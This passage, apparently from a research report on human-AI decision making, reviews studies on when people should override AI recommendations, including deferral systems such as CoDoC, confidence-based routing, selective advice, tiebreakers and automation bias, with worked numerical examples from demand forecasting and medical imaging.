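3. Check whether the doctor's answers still go together with the illness inside a group.
4. If they do, predict the illness in that group from the doctor's answer.

"Go together" here means having a *covariance* other than zero. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. The second step requires that, within the group, the covariance between any model's prediction and the outcome Y is at most some small number α. Alur and colleagues prove that using the doctor's answer H then lowers the average squared error in the group, compared with any model in the class, by at least

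4 × Cov(Y, H)² − 2α

Suppose a group has 100 patients, 50 of them ill, and the models can do no better than give everyone a 50% chance of being ill. The average squared error is 0.25. The doctor says "ill" for 40 of the 50 ill patients and for 20 of the 50 healthy ones. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.10, which guarantees an improvement of 0.04 if α is zero. Of the 60 patients she calls ill, 67% are ill, and of the other 40, 25% are. Predicting these percentages lowers the error to 0.208, which is slightly more than the guaranteed improvement.

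The researchers applied the method to 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists had checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Over all 500, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But in a group of 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms classified every patient as having a collapsed lung, while the radiologists correctly recognised that some did not.

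The published rates fit a group of 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without. From this one can work out how often each radiologist disagreed with the algorithms, and how often the disagreement was correct:

| Radiologist | Collapsed lungs recognised | Other patients cleared | Disagreements with the algorithms | Correct disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 35 | 18 (51%) |
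| 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 49 | 20 (41%) |
| 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 15 | 8 (53%) |

The algorithms were wrong on 28% of the cases in this group. When a radiologist disagreed with them, the chance that they were wrong rose to between 41% and 53%, so the radiologists had information that the algorithms missed. This meets the condition for avoiding the absorption objection, at least for these eight algorithms.

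The practical gain is smaller than it looks, however. Always siding with the radiologist in this group would have given one more right answer for radiologist 1 or 3, and nine fewer for radiologist 2. Alur and colleagues report a clear advantage for the radiologists because their measure gives a score of zero to any rule that gives everyone the same answer. If missing a collapsed lung is much worse than a false alarm, a hospital should not accept these overrides without some way of telling the better ones from the rest.

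It is also unclear how long the radiologists' advantage would last. They had no information beyond the X-rays, so a better algorithm could in principle learn to see what they saw. Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound, since a doctor who can examine the patient has more information. But the "right" answers were the majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the advantage may come from habits that radiologists share.

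In the researchers' other experiment, people guessed from photographs whether groups had solved an escape-room puzzle. A model was right 72.2% of the time and the best group of guessers 67.3%. The people's guesses still added information in every set of cases that the model scored alike. But the model had only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, while the people saw the whole picture. An AI that could see the photograph might pick up much of the information the people added.

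### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral system from Google researchers for hospitals that cannot modify their AI. To train CoDoC, a hospital needs the AI's confidence score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. For a new case, CoDoC uses only the confidence score, not the image.

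CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each level of the AI's confidence score. Suppose at scores near 0.05 the AI is right 99% of the time and clinicians 97%, while at scores near 0.5 the AI is right 60% of the time and clinicians 80%. CoDoC would keep the AI's answer for scores near 0.05 and send cases with scores near 0.5 to a clinician. The hospital can set how much a missed cancer counts compared with a false alarm.

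Cancers are rare, and one of the American training sets contained only 26, so a handful of cases could shift the boundaries a long way. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates using cases with similar scores. With small data sets, this worked better than searching for the boundaries that best fitted the training cases, but with large ones it made little difference.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a cancer confirmed by biopsy within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and sometimes a third opinion settles the matter. The researchers compared this double reading with CoDoC, which passed cases to the same double reading when it did not rely on the AI:

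| | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same rate of false negatives. The rates in their table imply a reduction closer to 20%, from about 39 to 31 false positives per 1,000 women without cancer. The combination did better than both the clinicians and the AI, even though the AI was worse than the clinicians on both measures. They also report 66% less work for clinicians, with readings per woman falling from 2.1 to 0.7.

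CoDoC did not always help. The researchers also tested it on chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, with five commercial systems that select people for tuberculosis tests. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15% for three of the systems but did not improve the two best. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed it to use up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with these advantages, it hardly improved on the two best systems. Any hospital with old records could run this check before it buys a deferral system. However, the check can only rule out rules that use the AI's confidence alone. An override classifier also uses the clinician's answer, which might distinguish between cases with the same score.

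All these results come from historical records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe the work as theoretical, with no trial in real clinics. The clinicians in the records read ordinary batches of images. With CoDoC they would read mainly the cases that are difficult for the AI, with more cancers among them, and the records can't show how that would change their judgement.

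### Later tests of confidence-based routing

Researchers have since tried the same idea with language models, mostly without a useful gain. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), GPT-5-mini and human raters answered questions that tested knowledge, careful reading and the ability to detect deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the human raters was right 49.9% of the time. Sending questions to humans when the AI's confidence was low raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have gained 8.9 points, because the humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a human.

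Shi and colleagues tested many more combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, 260 in all. For each one they picked the routing rule after seeing which did best on the test questions, which favours routing. Routing was still 0.3 percentage points worse on average than the better of the human and the AI. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were compared, its stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time. That signal was too weak for routing to benefit from Sonnet and the humans making different mistakes.

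*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people worked with several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more the person and the AI together outperformed whichever of them was more accurate alone. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing an AI to combine with human judgement.

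These failures do not show that override classifiers would fail in the same way. The routing rules in these comparisons relied on how confident the AI and the humans were. Baker's classifier and the grocery study instead used the size and direction of the change, and those features mattered a good deal.

### When people do the picking

Most workplaces have no third model, so the operator sees the AI's answer and decides when to follow it. There is far more evidence on how well this works. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

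To compare experiments with different scales, the researchers expressed each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Human and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when the human is better | +0.46 |
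| The better of the two, when the AI is better | −0.54 |

AI advice generally helped people, but where the AI was stronger than the human, the two together did worse than the AI alone. This comparison is slightly harsh on the pair, because the higher scorer in a small experiment has often been a little lucky. But that luck can hardly explain the gap between +0.46 and −0.54.

The review gives two examples from the same set of experiments, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is better than either the people or the AI did alone.

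The formula for picking a side helps explain the difference. If the mistakes were independent, people would have needed to pick the right party in more than 69% of disagreements about hotel reviews to beat the AI, and their results correspond to about 60%. For the birds, they needed more than 61% to beat their own unaided accuracy, and they reached about 86%. The two thresholds were similar, but people were much better at judging disagreements about birds. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI with it.

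People may also mistake an AI's agreement for independent confirmation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own. If a shadow on an X-ray misleads both the radiologist and the AI, the radiologist may treat the AI's answer as a second opinion when both have made the same mistake.

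The experiments in the 2024 review mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same kind of analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans and AI together again did better than humans alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). The −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, because most of the others didn't test the AI alone. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 review's −0.23, so there is no good evidence that the gap has grown. Without the most unusual experiments, the −0.35 shrinks to −0.20.

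AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. But two largely separate bodies of research have now produced similar findings. Results were better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. Such tasks may also differ in other ways, so the researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments.

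Both reviews measure how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's. A third model might choose better, and the losses they report show how much it could gain. The reviews also show that always following the AI is a hard baseline to beat when the AI is better than the people.

### Stronger AI

As AI improves, a classifier has less to gain and needs better evidence to gain it. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, her mistakes are independent of the AI's, and the AI gets steadily better:

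| AI's accuracy | Perfect picking | Most there is to gain | Doctor right in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 16 points | 50% |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points | 31% |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points | 17% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 points | 4% |

When both mistakes are equally bad, accepting an override is justified only if the classifier finds features that are more common among correct overrides than among incorrect ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, these features must be more than 2.25 times as common (180/80). At 99%, they must be about 25 times as common, and few features of an override are that informative.

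The classifier also has few correct overrides to train on. If the AI is right 99% of the time, this doctor correctly overrides it in only 8 of every 1,000 cases, so collecting 500 correct overrides would take 62,500 cases.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its model, a person who uses the AI imperfectly can still do better than either the person or the AI alone, but only until the AI becomes strong enough to do better without the person. The more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the sooner that point arrives. The tuberculosis results are consistent with this, since CoDoC helped with the three weaker systems but not with the two strongest.

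But the doctor in the table gives her own answer to every case and overrides the AI whenever the two differ. A good operator can be far more selective. Suppose the AI is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and the operator overrides it only 12 times, each time because a phone call or a visit told her something the AI could not have known. If 8 of the 12 overrides are correct, accepting them all raises the number of correct answers to 994, even though she might do much worse than the AI if she had to answer all 1,000 cases alone.

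With a strong AI, the operator's overall accuracy matters much less than whether she overrides only when she knows something the AI doesn't. The minority of bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have had this advantage, since they used information that its score left out. An organisation can lose the advantage by recording that information and giving it to the AI, which would be a good outcome. It can also lose it by asking operators to check everything, because they would then make many uninformed overrides and only a few informed ones.

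## Showing the estimate to the people who decide

An override classifier is useful only if its estimate reaches someone who can act on it. When the lemonade planner raises her forecast from 100 to 130 bottles and the classifier gives the change a 62% chance of helping, the supermarket chain has to decide who sees that figure, when and in what form, and whether to show a figure for every override or only for some.

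The planner knows about the street festival and can weigh it against the score, but she has a stake in her own forecast. Her supervisor has less reason to defend the 130 but usually knows less about the store. If only the supervisor sees the score, he also needs the planner's reason, or he will judge the override without the one fact that might justify it.

The chain would do better to show the score after the planner has settled on a number, while she can still change the order. If she sees the score while typing, she can raise the score by making a smaller change. With the weights from the logistic regression example, an increase to 130 bottles scores 62% and an increase to 115 scores 67%. The smaller increase is more likely to be correct because sales need only exceed 107.5 bottles, but it can also be less accurate. If the store sells 125, a forecast of 115 misses by 10 and a forecast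 of 130 misses by only 5. This recommendation is based on the arithmetic, not on an experiment.

The chain could present the estimate as a percentage or as a record of how similar overrides turned out. It could also just ask the planner for her reason when the score is low, and show nothing otherwise. She can't tell what to do from a percentage alone, because at the cut-offs worked out earlier, 62% is enough to accept a change to the lemonade forecast but not a change to the fresh sandwich forecast.

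### The supervisor experiments

In the experiments most like using an override classifier in practice, a supervisor received the estimate and chose between an AI's demand forecast and a planner's revision of it. In the first of two laboratory studies, Khosrowabadi and colleagues told supervisors how likely revisions were to improve the forecast, using aggregate figures that did not distinguish between types of revision. They found evidence of over-optimism (expecting a better result than the evidence supports) and mean anchoring (staying too close to an average when the evidence points away from it).

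An aggregate figure is also awkward to use. If accepting a bad revision is as harmful as rejecting a good one, a supervisor who knows only that 30% of revisions help should reject them all, and one who knows only that 70% help should accept them all. Either policy is hard to follow when the revisions look so different.

The second study split the guidance by the direction and size of the revision. The invented figures below show why this could help:

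| Revisions | Number | Improved the forecast | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Increases | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50% |

A supervisor who knows only the 50% figure can't expect to choose the better forecast more than half the time. With the other two figures, the supervisor can accept the cuts and reject the increases, and will choose the better forecast 70% of the time.

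Khosrowabadi and colleagues varied how salient and how detailed this guidance was. They called it more *salient* when the probabilities were further apart, such as 75% and 33% rather than 55% and 47%. At the same level of detail, supervisors' use of more salient and less salient guidance did not differ significantly. Adding detail to the more salient guidance increased its use.

Salience had no significant effect, which is a little worrying because guidance is more useful when the probabilities are far apart, and supervisors ought to rely on it more then. People may be responding to the presence of guidance more than to its content, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove there was no effect. The practical lesson for a firm is to split the figures where the groups really differ. Supervisors' use of the guidance also doesn't show how much the final forecasts improve. And a laboratory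 can't easily reproduce what happens when a supervisor rejects the same colleague's work every week.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, describe this guidance as "behavioral nudges". A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. Baker (2021), in *Maximizing Forecast Value Added through Machine Learning and "Nudges"*, had already proposed combining nudges with a model that predicts the forecast value added of overrides. For instance, a planner about to enter a large increase might see a message that most past increases of that size had made the forecast worse. The supervisor experiments give this idea some support, but they tested people reviewing someone else's change, and planners may react differently to a message about their own.

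### Estimating the operator's own chance of being right

Many systems show how confident the AI is and leave people to compare that with their own ability. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated both sides of the comparison. Participants saw five facts about a person, including age, occupation and weekly working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first answered 20 cases alone. Software turned the answers into if-then rules, and the participant corrected any rule that looked wrong.

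For each new case, the system found the ten most similar cases with known answers and applied the participant's rules to them. It then averaged the results, giving less weight to cases that were less similar:

chance of being right = average of [w × r + (1 − w) × 0.5], where w = 2 / (2 + distance)

Here r is 1 if the rules gave the right answer and 0 if they didn't. If all ten cases are at a distance of 2, w is 0.5, so each right answer counts as 0.75 and each wrong one as 0.25. With seven right and three wrong, the estimate is 60%. This is closer to 50% than the raw 70% is, because the ten cases are only loosely similar to the new one.

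In a test on 30 people, the estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with actual accuracy. When only the person or only the AI was right, comparing each one's estimated chance of being right identified the correct one in 76.4% of cases. Trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70% did so in 66.7%. Asking people how sure they were would not have worked, because in another small study people's stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

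The main experiment had 289 valid participants and compared three ways of using the estimates against two simpler arrangements. The AI alone was right 70% of the time.

| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer, with the estimated chances of both | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer first if the AI was likelier to be right, otherwise only after their own | 76.7% |
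| An explanation in every case, but the AI's answer only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Showing people the AI's confidence did not help, because they followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. Changing the order of the answers worked best and was the only method significantly better than showing confidence at the 5% level (p = 0.027, against 0.078 for the other two). The gain was modest, about one more right answer per person in 20 cases.

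In cases where the person was more likely to be right but the AI was right too, people who had the AI's answer hidden from them did worse than those who could see it.

Among the 59 people who saw both chances, 19 said they followed whichever was higher, 15 ignored the figures, and 14 doubted that a system could estimate their ability. Five said a low figure made them less confident. People whose screens only changed the order of the answers found the estimate of their ability more acceptable than people who saw it as a number did.

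A planner would have better grounds for doubting the estimate than these participants had. Everyone in the experiment, including the AI, worked from the same five facts, so nobody had outside information, such as news of a festival. Ma and colleagues estimated how well a person's usual rules work on similar cases, which is a poor guide to an override made because the usual rules don't apply.

### Advice only where it is likely to help

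An algorithm's advice can make a person's good prediction worse. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) examined data from an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release. In 36% of cases, the person's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's. In 32% of those cases, seeing the algorithm's prediction made the person's prediction less accurate.

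Noti and Chen trained a random forest to decide when to show people an algorithm's advice. A person first predicts a defendant's risk. The model then uses this prediction, the algorithm's prediction and the facts of the case to estimate whether the algorithm's prediction is more accurate. If it is, the person sees the algorithm's prediction and can change their answer; otherwise, their first answer stands. The training data were 6,250 predictions by 250 people, each labeled 1 if the algorithm's prediction was more accurate and 0 otherwise. The model is almost an override classifier, but it assesses the answer a person gives before seeing the recommendation.

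In the experiment, 1,096 people recruited online each assessed 50 defendants. The quadratic score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so a prediction of 30% for someone who broke the terms scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

| When people saw the advice | Correctly shown or withheld | Quadratic score | Advice followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | – |
| Always, after their first answer | 42.0% | 0.770 | 30.5% |
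| At random | 58.4% | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the learned rule chose | 74.1% | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it really was better | 100% | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The learned rule led to better predictions than constant advice, and the last row shows how much more a perfect rule could add. The 74.1% should be compared with a baseline of 62.5%. In that group, the algorithm beat the person's first answer 37.5% of the time, so a rule that never showed advice would have been correct in the remaining cases.

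With the learned rule, people did about as well as the algorithm alone, which had a quadratic score of about 0.80. They scored higher than the algorithm on a second measure, the linear score (0.622 against about 0.60), but that measure rewards exaggeration. For a defendant with a true risk of 30%, a prediction of 30% scores 0.58 on average, while a prediction of zero scores 0.70.

People also took advice more seriously when they saw it less often, which Noti and Chen call a *scarcity effect*. Even when advice was shown at random, people who happened to see less of it followed it more. Constant advice also led people to almost stop predicting a risk of zero, which the algorithm never predicted. Without advice, people predicted zero in 10.5% of cases and were unusually accurate when they did. With the learned rule they kept this strength, predicting zero in 11.0% of cases.

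However, the learned rule made people miss more of the defendants who went on to break the terms. Counting any prediction above 30% as high risk, people missed 51.4% of these defendants, compared with 41.8% under constant advice. They wrongly flagged 22.9% of the other defendants, compared with 38.0% under constant advice. Whether a court would want this tradeoff depends on how serious it considers each kind of mistake. The participants were members of the public, and judges may respond to advice differently.

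McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, start from the observation that people decide for themselves when to follow a recommendation. They split the value of a set of recommendations into two parts:

value = result if people always obeyed + gain or loss from the cases where they don't

Most developers maximise only the first part. Suppose managers make the right decision 90% of the time when hiring engineers and 60% of the time when hiring sales staff, while the algorithm is right 91% and 75% of the time. Recommendations about engineers can add at most one percentage point to managers' accuracy, and may lead them to disregard something they learned in an interview. Recommendations about sales staff can add up to 15 points. A designer who expects managers to comply mainly where they decide badly should therefore train the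 system on managers' mistakes, as well as on which applicants turned out well, and have it give no recommendation where managers already decide well.

In one experiment, each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. They outperformed both people without help and any of the algorithms alone. To train such an algorithm, a firm would need records of decisions people made without advice, which an ordinary log of overrides doesn't contain.

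Withholding advice also has theoretical support. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models people who treat the AI's answer as independent of their own, as the radiologists mentioned earlier did. In the model, when the AI is weak and its information partly overlaps with theirs, this mistake does more harm than the advice does good, so withholding the advice is best. The choice of supporting material can also matter. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending more accurately when an algorithm chose which of a language model's analyses to show them than with several simpler ways of presenting them.

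### What people make of silence

If people know that a system sometimes withholds advice, they can draw conclusions from its absence. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with clinicians in which the system withheld predictions that might mislead them. This undid part of the harm from inaccurate predictions. But clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld its prediction missed significantly more of the cases that needed action. Some may have taken the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, rather than that the AI was unreliable on that case.

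The wording of an explanation could encourage this mistake. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a personal finance experiment in which participants learn that the AI offers recommendations only when they would be highly valuable. Participants choose an option and then see either a recommendation or the message "No advice available." A participant could reasonably take that message as approval of their choice.

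An override classifier that produces only warnings would have the same problem. Suppose the chain warns planners when a change to a sandwich forecast scores below 40%. A planner who gets no warning may assume that her change scored well, although a score of 45% means that it will probably make the forecast worse.

### Calibrated figures that separate good overrides from bad ones

The experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* showed that people gain more from an AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers call this property *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is distinct from calibration. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50%, the scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

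Their formula gives the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI whenever its answer is likelier to be right than her own. Take a person who is right 70% of the time on every kind of case, and two AIs:

| | AI's accuracy | Sensitivity | Person and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 | 75% | 60% | 76.0% |
| AI 2 | 70% | 85% | 81.3% |

AI 2 is less accurate but a better partner, because its confidence scores show the person when to rely on her own judgment. If she had nothing to contribute, only the AI's accuracy would matter. The formula assumes that she reads the scores perfectly, but the participants in the supervisor experiments evidently didn't.

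Recalibration can't improve sensitivity, so a chain should check how well its classifier separates helpful overrides from harmful ones before working on the display. If every score falls between 55% and 65% and the cut-off is 25%, the advice will always be to accept, and planners will soon learn to close the window without reading it.

### A second person instead of a second model

An organisation could ask another person instead of using the classifier. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten data sets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In their method, a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie.

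This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. The difference comes from how each method settles disagreements:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Person decides after seeing the advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: sided with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

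People who saw the advice mostly stuck to their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. Tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend. They accepted more of the AI's mistakes because the same cases tend to be difficult for both people and AIs, but the AI was right more than half the time.

In every 100 cases, there were about 34 disagreements, and the AI was right in 21 of them. People who saw the advice ended up right in about 17.5 of the 34 (0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13), and tiebreakers in about 21 (0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13). Always siding with the AI would also have given the right answer in 21. On average, then, the tiebreaker made up for what people lost by rejecting good advice but did no better than the AI alone. In the data sets where people with advice already beat the AI alone, however, the tiebreaker improved the result further.

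The method adds a lot of work because it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that job to the most accurate people, since they would see only the disputed cases. Among the least accurate people, replacing the AI's advice with a highly accurate tiebreaker raised accuracy by 17 points. Where people were barely better than chance, as with fake hotel reviews, the method sometimes did worse than an AI that explained its advice.

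All of these results come from combining recorded answers on a computer. A real tiebreaker would probably know that the case was disputed, and might guess which answer came from the AI. She may also lack the private information behind the override. A second planner who hasn't heard about the festival will tend to agree with the AI's 100 bottles, so a tiebreaker who sees only the recorded data will often reject the overrides most worth keeping. Telling her about the festival would fix this but would make her judgment less independent. A chain could also use the second planner only for overrides whose scores fall close to the cut-off, where the classifier is least useful. Both suggestions rest on reasoning alone and need a trial.

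### Second opinions

An organisation can show a second person's opinion to the operator instead of letting that person decide. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. In the first, with 428 people, some participants always saw another person's answer too. They followed the AI less when it was wrong, but also less when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer and were more confident in their correct answers.

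The second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether participants thought the extra opinion came from a person or from another AI. An override classifier's score is in effect a second AI's opinion on a disputed case, so showing it every time could make planners doubt good overrides as well as bad ones.

In the third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed the AI less when it was wrong without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only if the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. This evidence is weaker than that from the other two experiments, because people who ask for help may differ from people who don't. Across everyone who had the option, the results looked much like those of the earlier experiments. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) compares letting people choose what information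 to receive with letting a learned rule choose, and finds the rule more useful whenever people follow the advice.

Software can help operators choose which colleague to consult. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) presents a method for finding the expert most likely to disagree with an AI trained on several experts' past judgements. The method calculates how the AI's prediction would shift if each expert's judgements counted slightly more in training, and picks the expert whose judgements would move it furthest in the opposite direction. The researchers tested it on 98 medical images whose quality six physicians had rated. Where the physicians were divided, the method found one who disagreed with the AI 72% of the time, compared with 64% for a method that modelled each physician separately. An expert who disagrees isn't necessarily right, and the researchers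 have not tested whether such opinions improve decisions.

### A sample message

The lemonade planner enters 130 bottles and clicks "save". Before the order goes out, she sees this:

> You raised lemonade at store 14 from 100 to 130 bottles.
>
> Planners made 50 similar increases last year. 31 of them (62%) brought the forecast closer to actual sales.
>
> "Similar" refers to the size and direction of the change and the system's recent accuracy. The figure does not include anything you know about this particular week.
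>
> For lemonade, a change is worth making if its chance of helping is above 25%.
>
> What do you know that the system may not? (Local event / Competitor / Other)
>
> Keep 130 – Go back to 100 – Ask a colleague

Some of its elements have experimental support, though none of it comes from planners reading about their own overrides.

| Element | Reason for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It appears after she enters her number | The classifier can use her answer, and she can't tune the number to the score | Noti and Chen and Ma and colleagues got good results when people answered first, but their participants were not professionals |
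| The figure covers increases of this size | An average over all overrides hides large differences | In the Khosrowabadi and colleagues experiments, detail increased use when the groups differed a lot, but the readers were supervisors |
| It gives a count as well as a percentage | She can see how much experience the figure summarises | Untested |
| It lists what the figure leaves out | She should give the festival extra weight | Untested |
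| It gives the cut-off | 62% alone doesn't tell her what to do | The cut-off follows from the costs, but its display is untested |
| It asks for her reason | A supervisor or colleague can then judge it, and the log improves | Untested in this form |
| It offers a colleague's opinion | A second opinion on request may do less harm than one that always appears | Weak support from Lu and colleagues |

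The table doesn't specify how often the message should appear. The scarcity effect is a reason to show it rarely, but planners may then take its absence as approval. One compromise is to show the full message only when the score is near or below the cut-off, and a short line such as "No comparison shown for this change; this is not an approval" the rest of the time. Nobody appears to have tested that line, and planners may stop reading it.

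The chain can test the whole message by showing it to a random half of its planners for a few months. It should randomise by planner, not by override, because a planner who has read the message twenty times will remember it when it doesn't appear. It should then compare the cost of the orders each half finally places. Counting how many planners went back to the AI's number would be easier, but a message that frightened planners out of good overrides would look like a success.

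## How people come to trust the wrong party

A classifier that scores overrides gives people a third party to trust, besides the AI and the operator. They can rely too much on any of the three, and each kind of over-trust leads to different errors.

| Party trusted too much | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | The operator accepts a recommendation that she had reason to change | The planner knows about the festival but leaves the lemonade forecast at 100 |
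| The operator | A wrong override takes effect despite good evidence against it | The planner raises the forecast on a hunch, and her supervisor approves it because she sounds sure |
| The override classifier | Someone follows the score despite better evidence | The planner types 13 instead of 130, and her supervisor approves it because large cuts usually score well |

Researchers usually call over-trust in the AI *automation bias*. They use the term *algorithm aversion* when operators trust their own judgement over a machine that does better.

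A single error doesn't prove over-trust, because a sound decision can turn out badly. Over-trust means making more errors of one kind than were unavoidable given the available evidence. It also concerns what people do. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, the act of accepting or overriding recommendations. Someone short of time, for example, may follow a system she doesn't trust.

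### What an override rate hides

An organisation can easily count how often its staff override the AI, but that count is a poor measure of whether they trust the right party. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the AI gets seven of ten yes/no decisions right and the operator overrides three of its recommendations.

| Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | AI mistakes accepted | Final accuracy |
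|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 60% |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 40% |

The override rate is 30% in every row. An operator who overrode three recommendations at random would average 58% accuracy, well below the AI's 70%. Schoeffer and colleagues call it over-reliance when people override less often than the AI is wrong, and under-reliance when they override more often. Neither term applies to any row of this table, because the override rate always equals the AI's 30% error rate, even in the last row, where the operator accepts every mistake and reverses three correct answers.

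The override rate is just as uninformative about a classifier. Suppose a supervisor cancels one of the three overrides in the second row because the classifier gave it a low score. Accuracy rises to 90% if he cancels the incorrect override and falls to 70% if he cancels a correct one. The operator has overridden 30% of the recommendations in both cases.

With two more numbers, an organisation can find out what is going on. In yes/no decisions,

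final accuracy = AI's accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

where the overrides are counted as shares of all decisions. Correct and wrong overrides also add up to the override rate, so

correct overrides = (override rate + final accuracy − AI's accuracy) / 2

Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical explanations that a system might show alongside a 70% accurate AI's recommendations. Both raise final accuracy from 50% to 60%, but people override 70% of recommendations with the first explanation and 10% with the second. These rates imply that, in every 100 decisions, people shown the first explanation fix all 30 of the AI's mistakes but also reverse 40 right answers, so they trust themselves too much. People shown the second accept all 30 mistakes and reverse ten right answers.

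The override rate alone shows that most overrides are wrong only when people override more than twice as often as the AI is wrong. They would then do better to follow the AI every time. For an AI with 90% accuracy, this happens above an override rate of 20%.

### Physicians and an AI that got worse

Over-trust in the AI should be easiest to see when the AI breaks down. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises an experiment from the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

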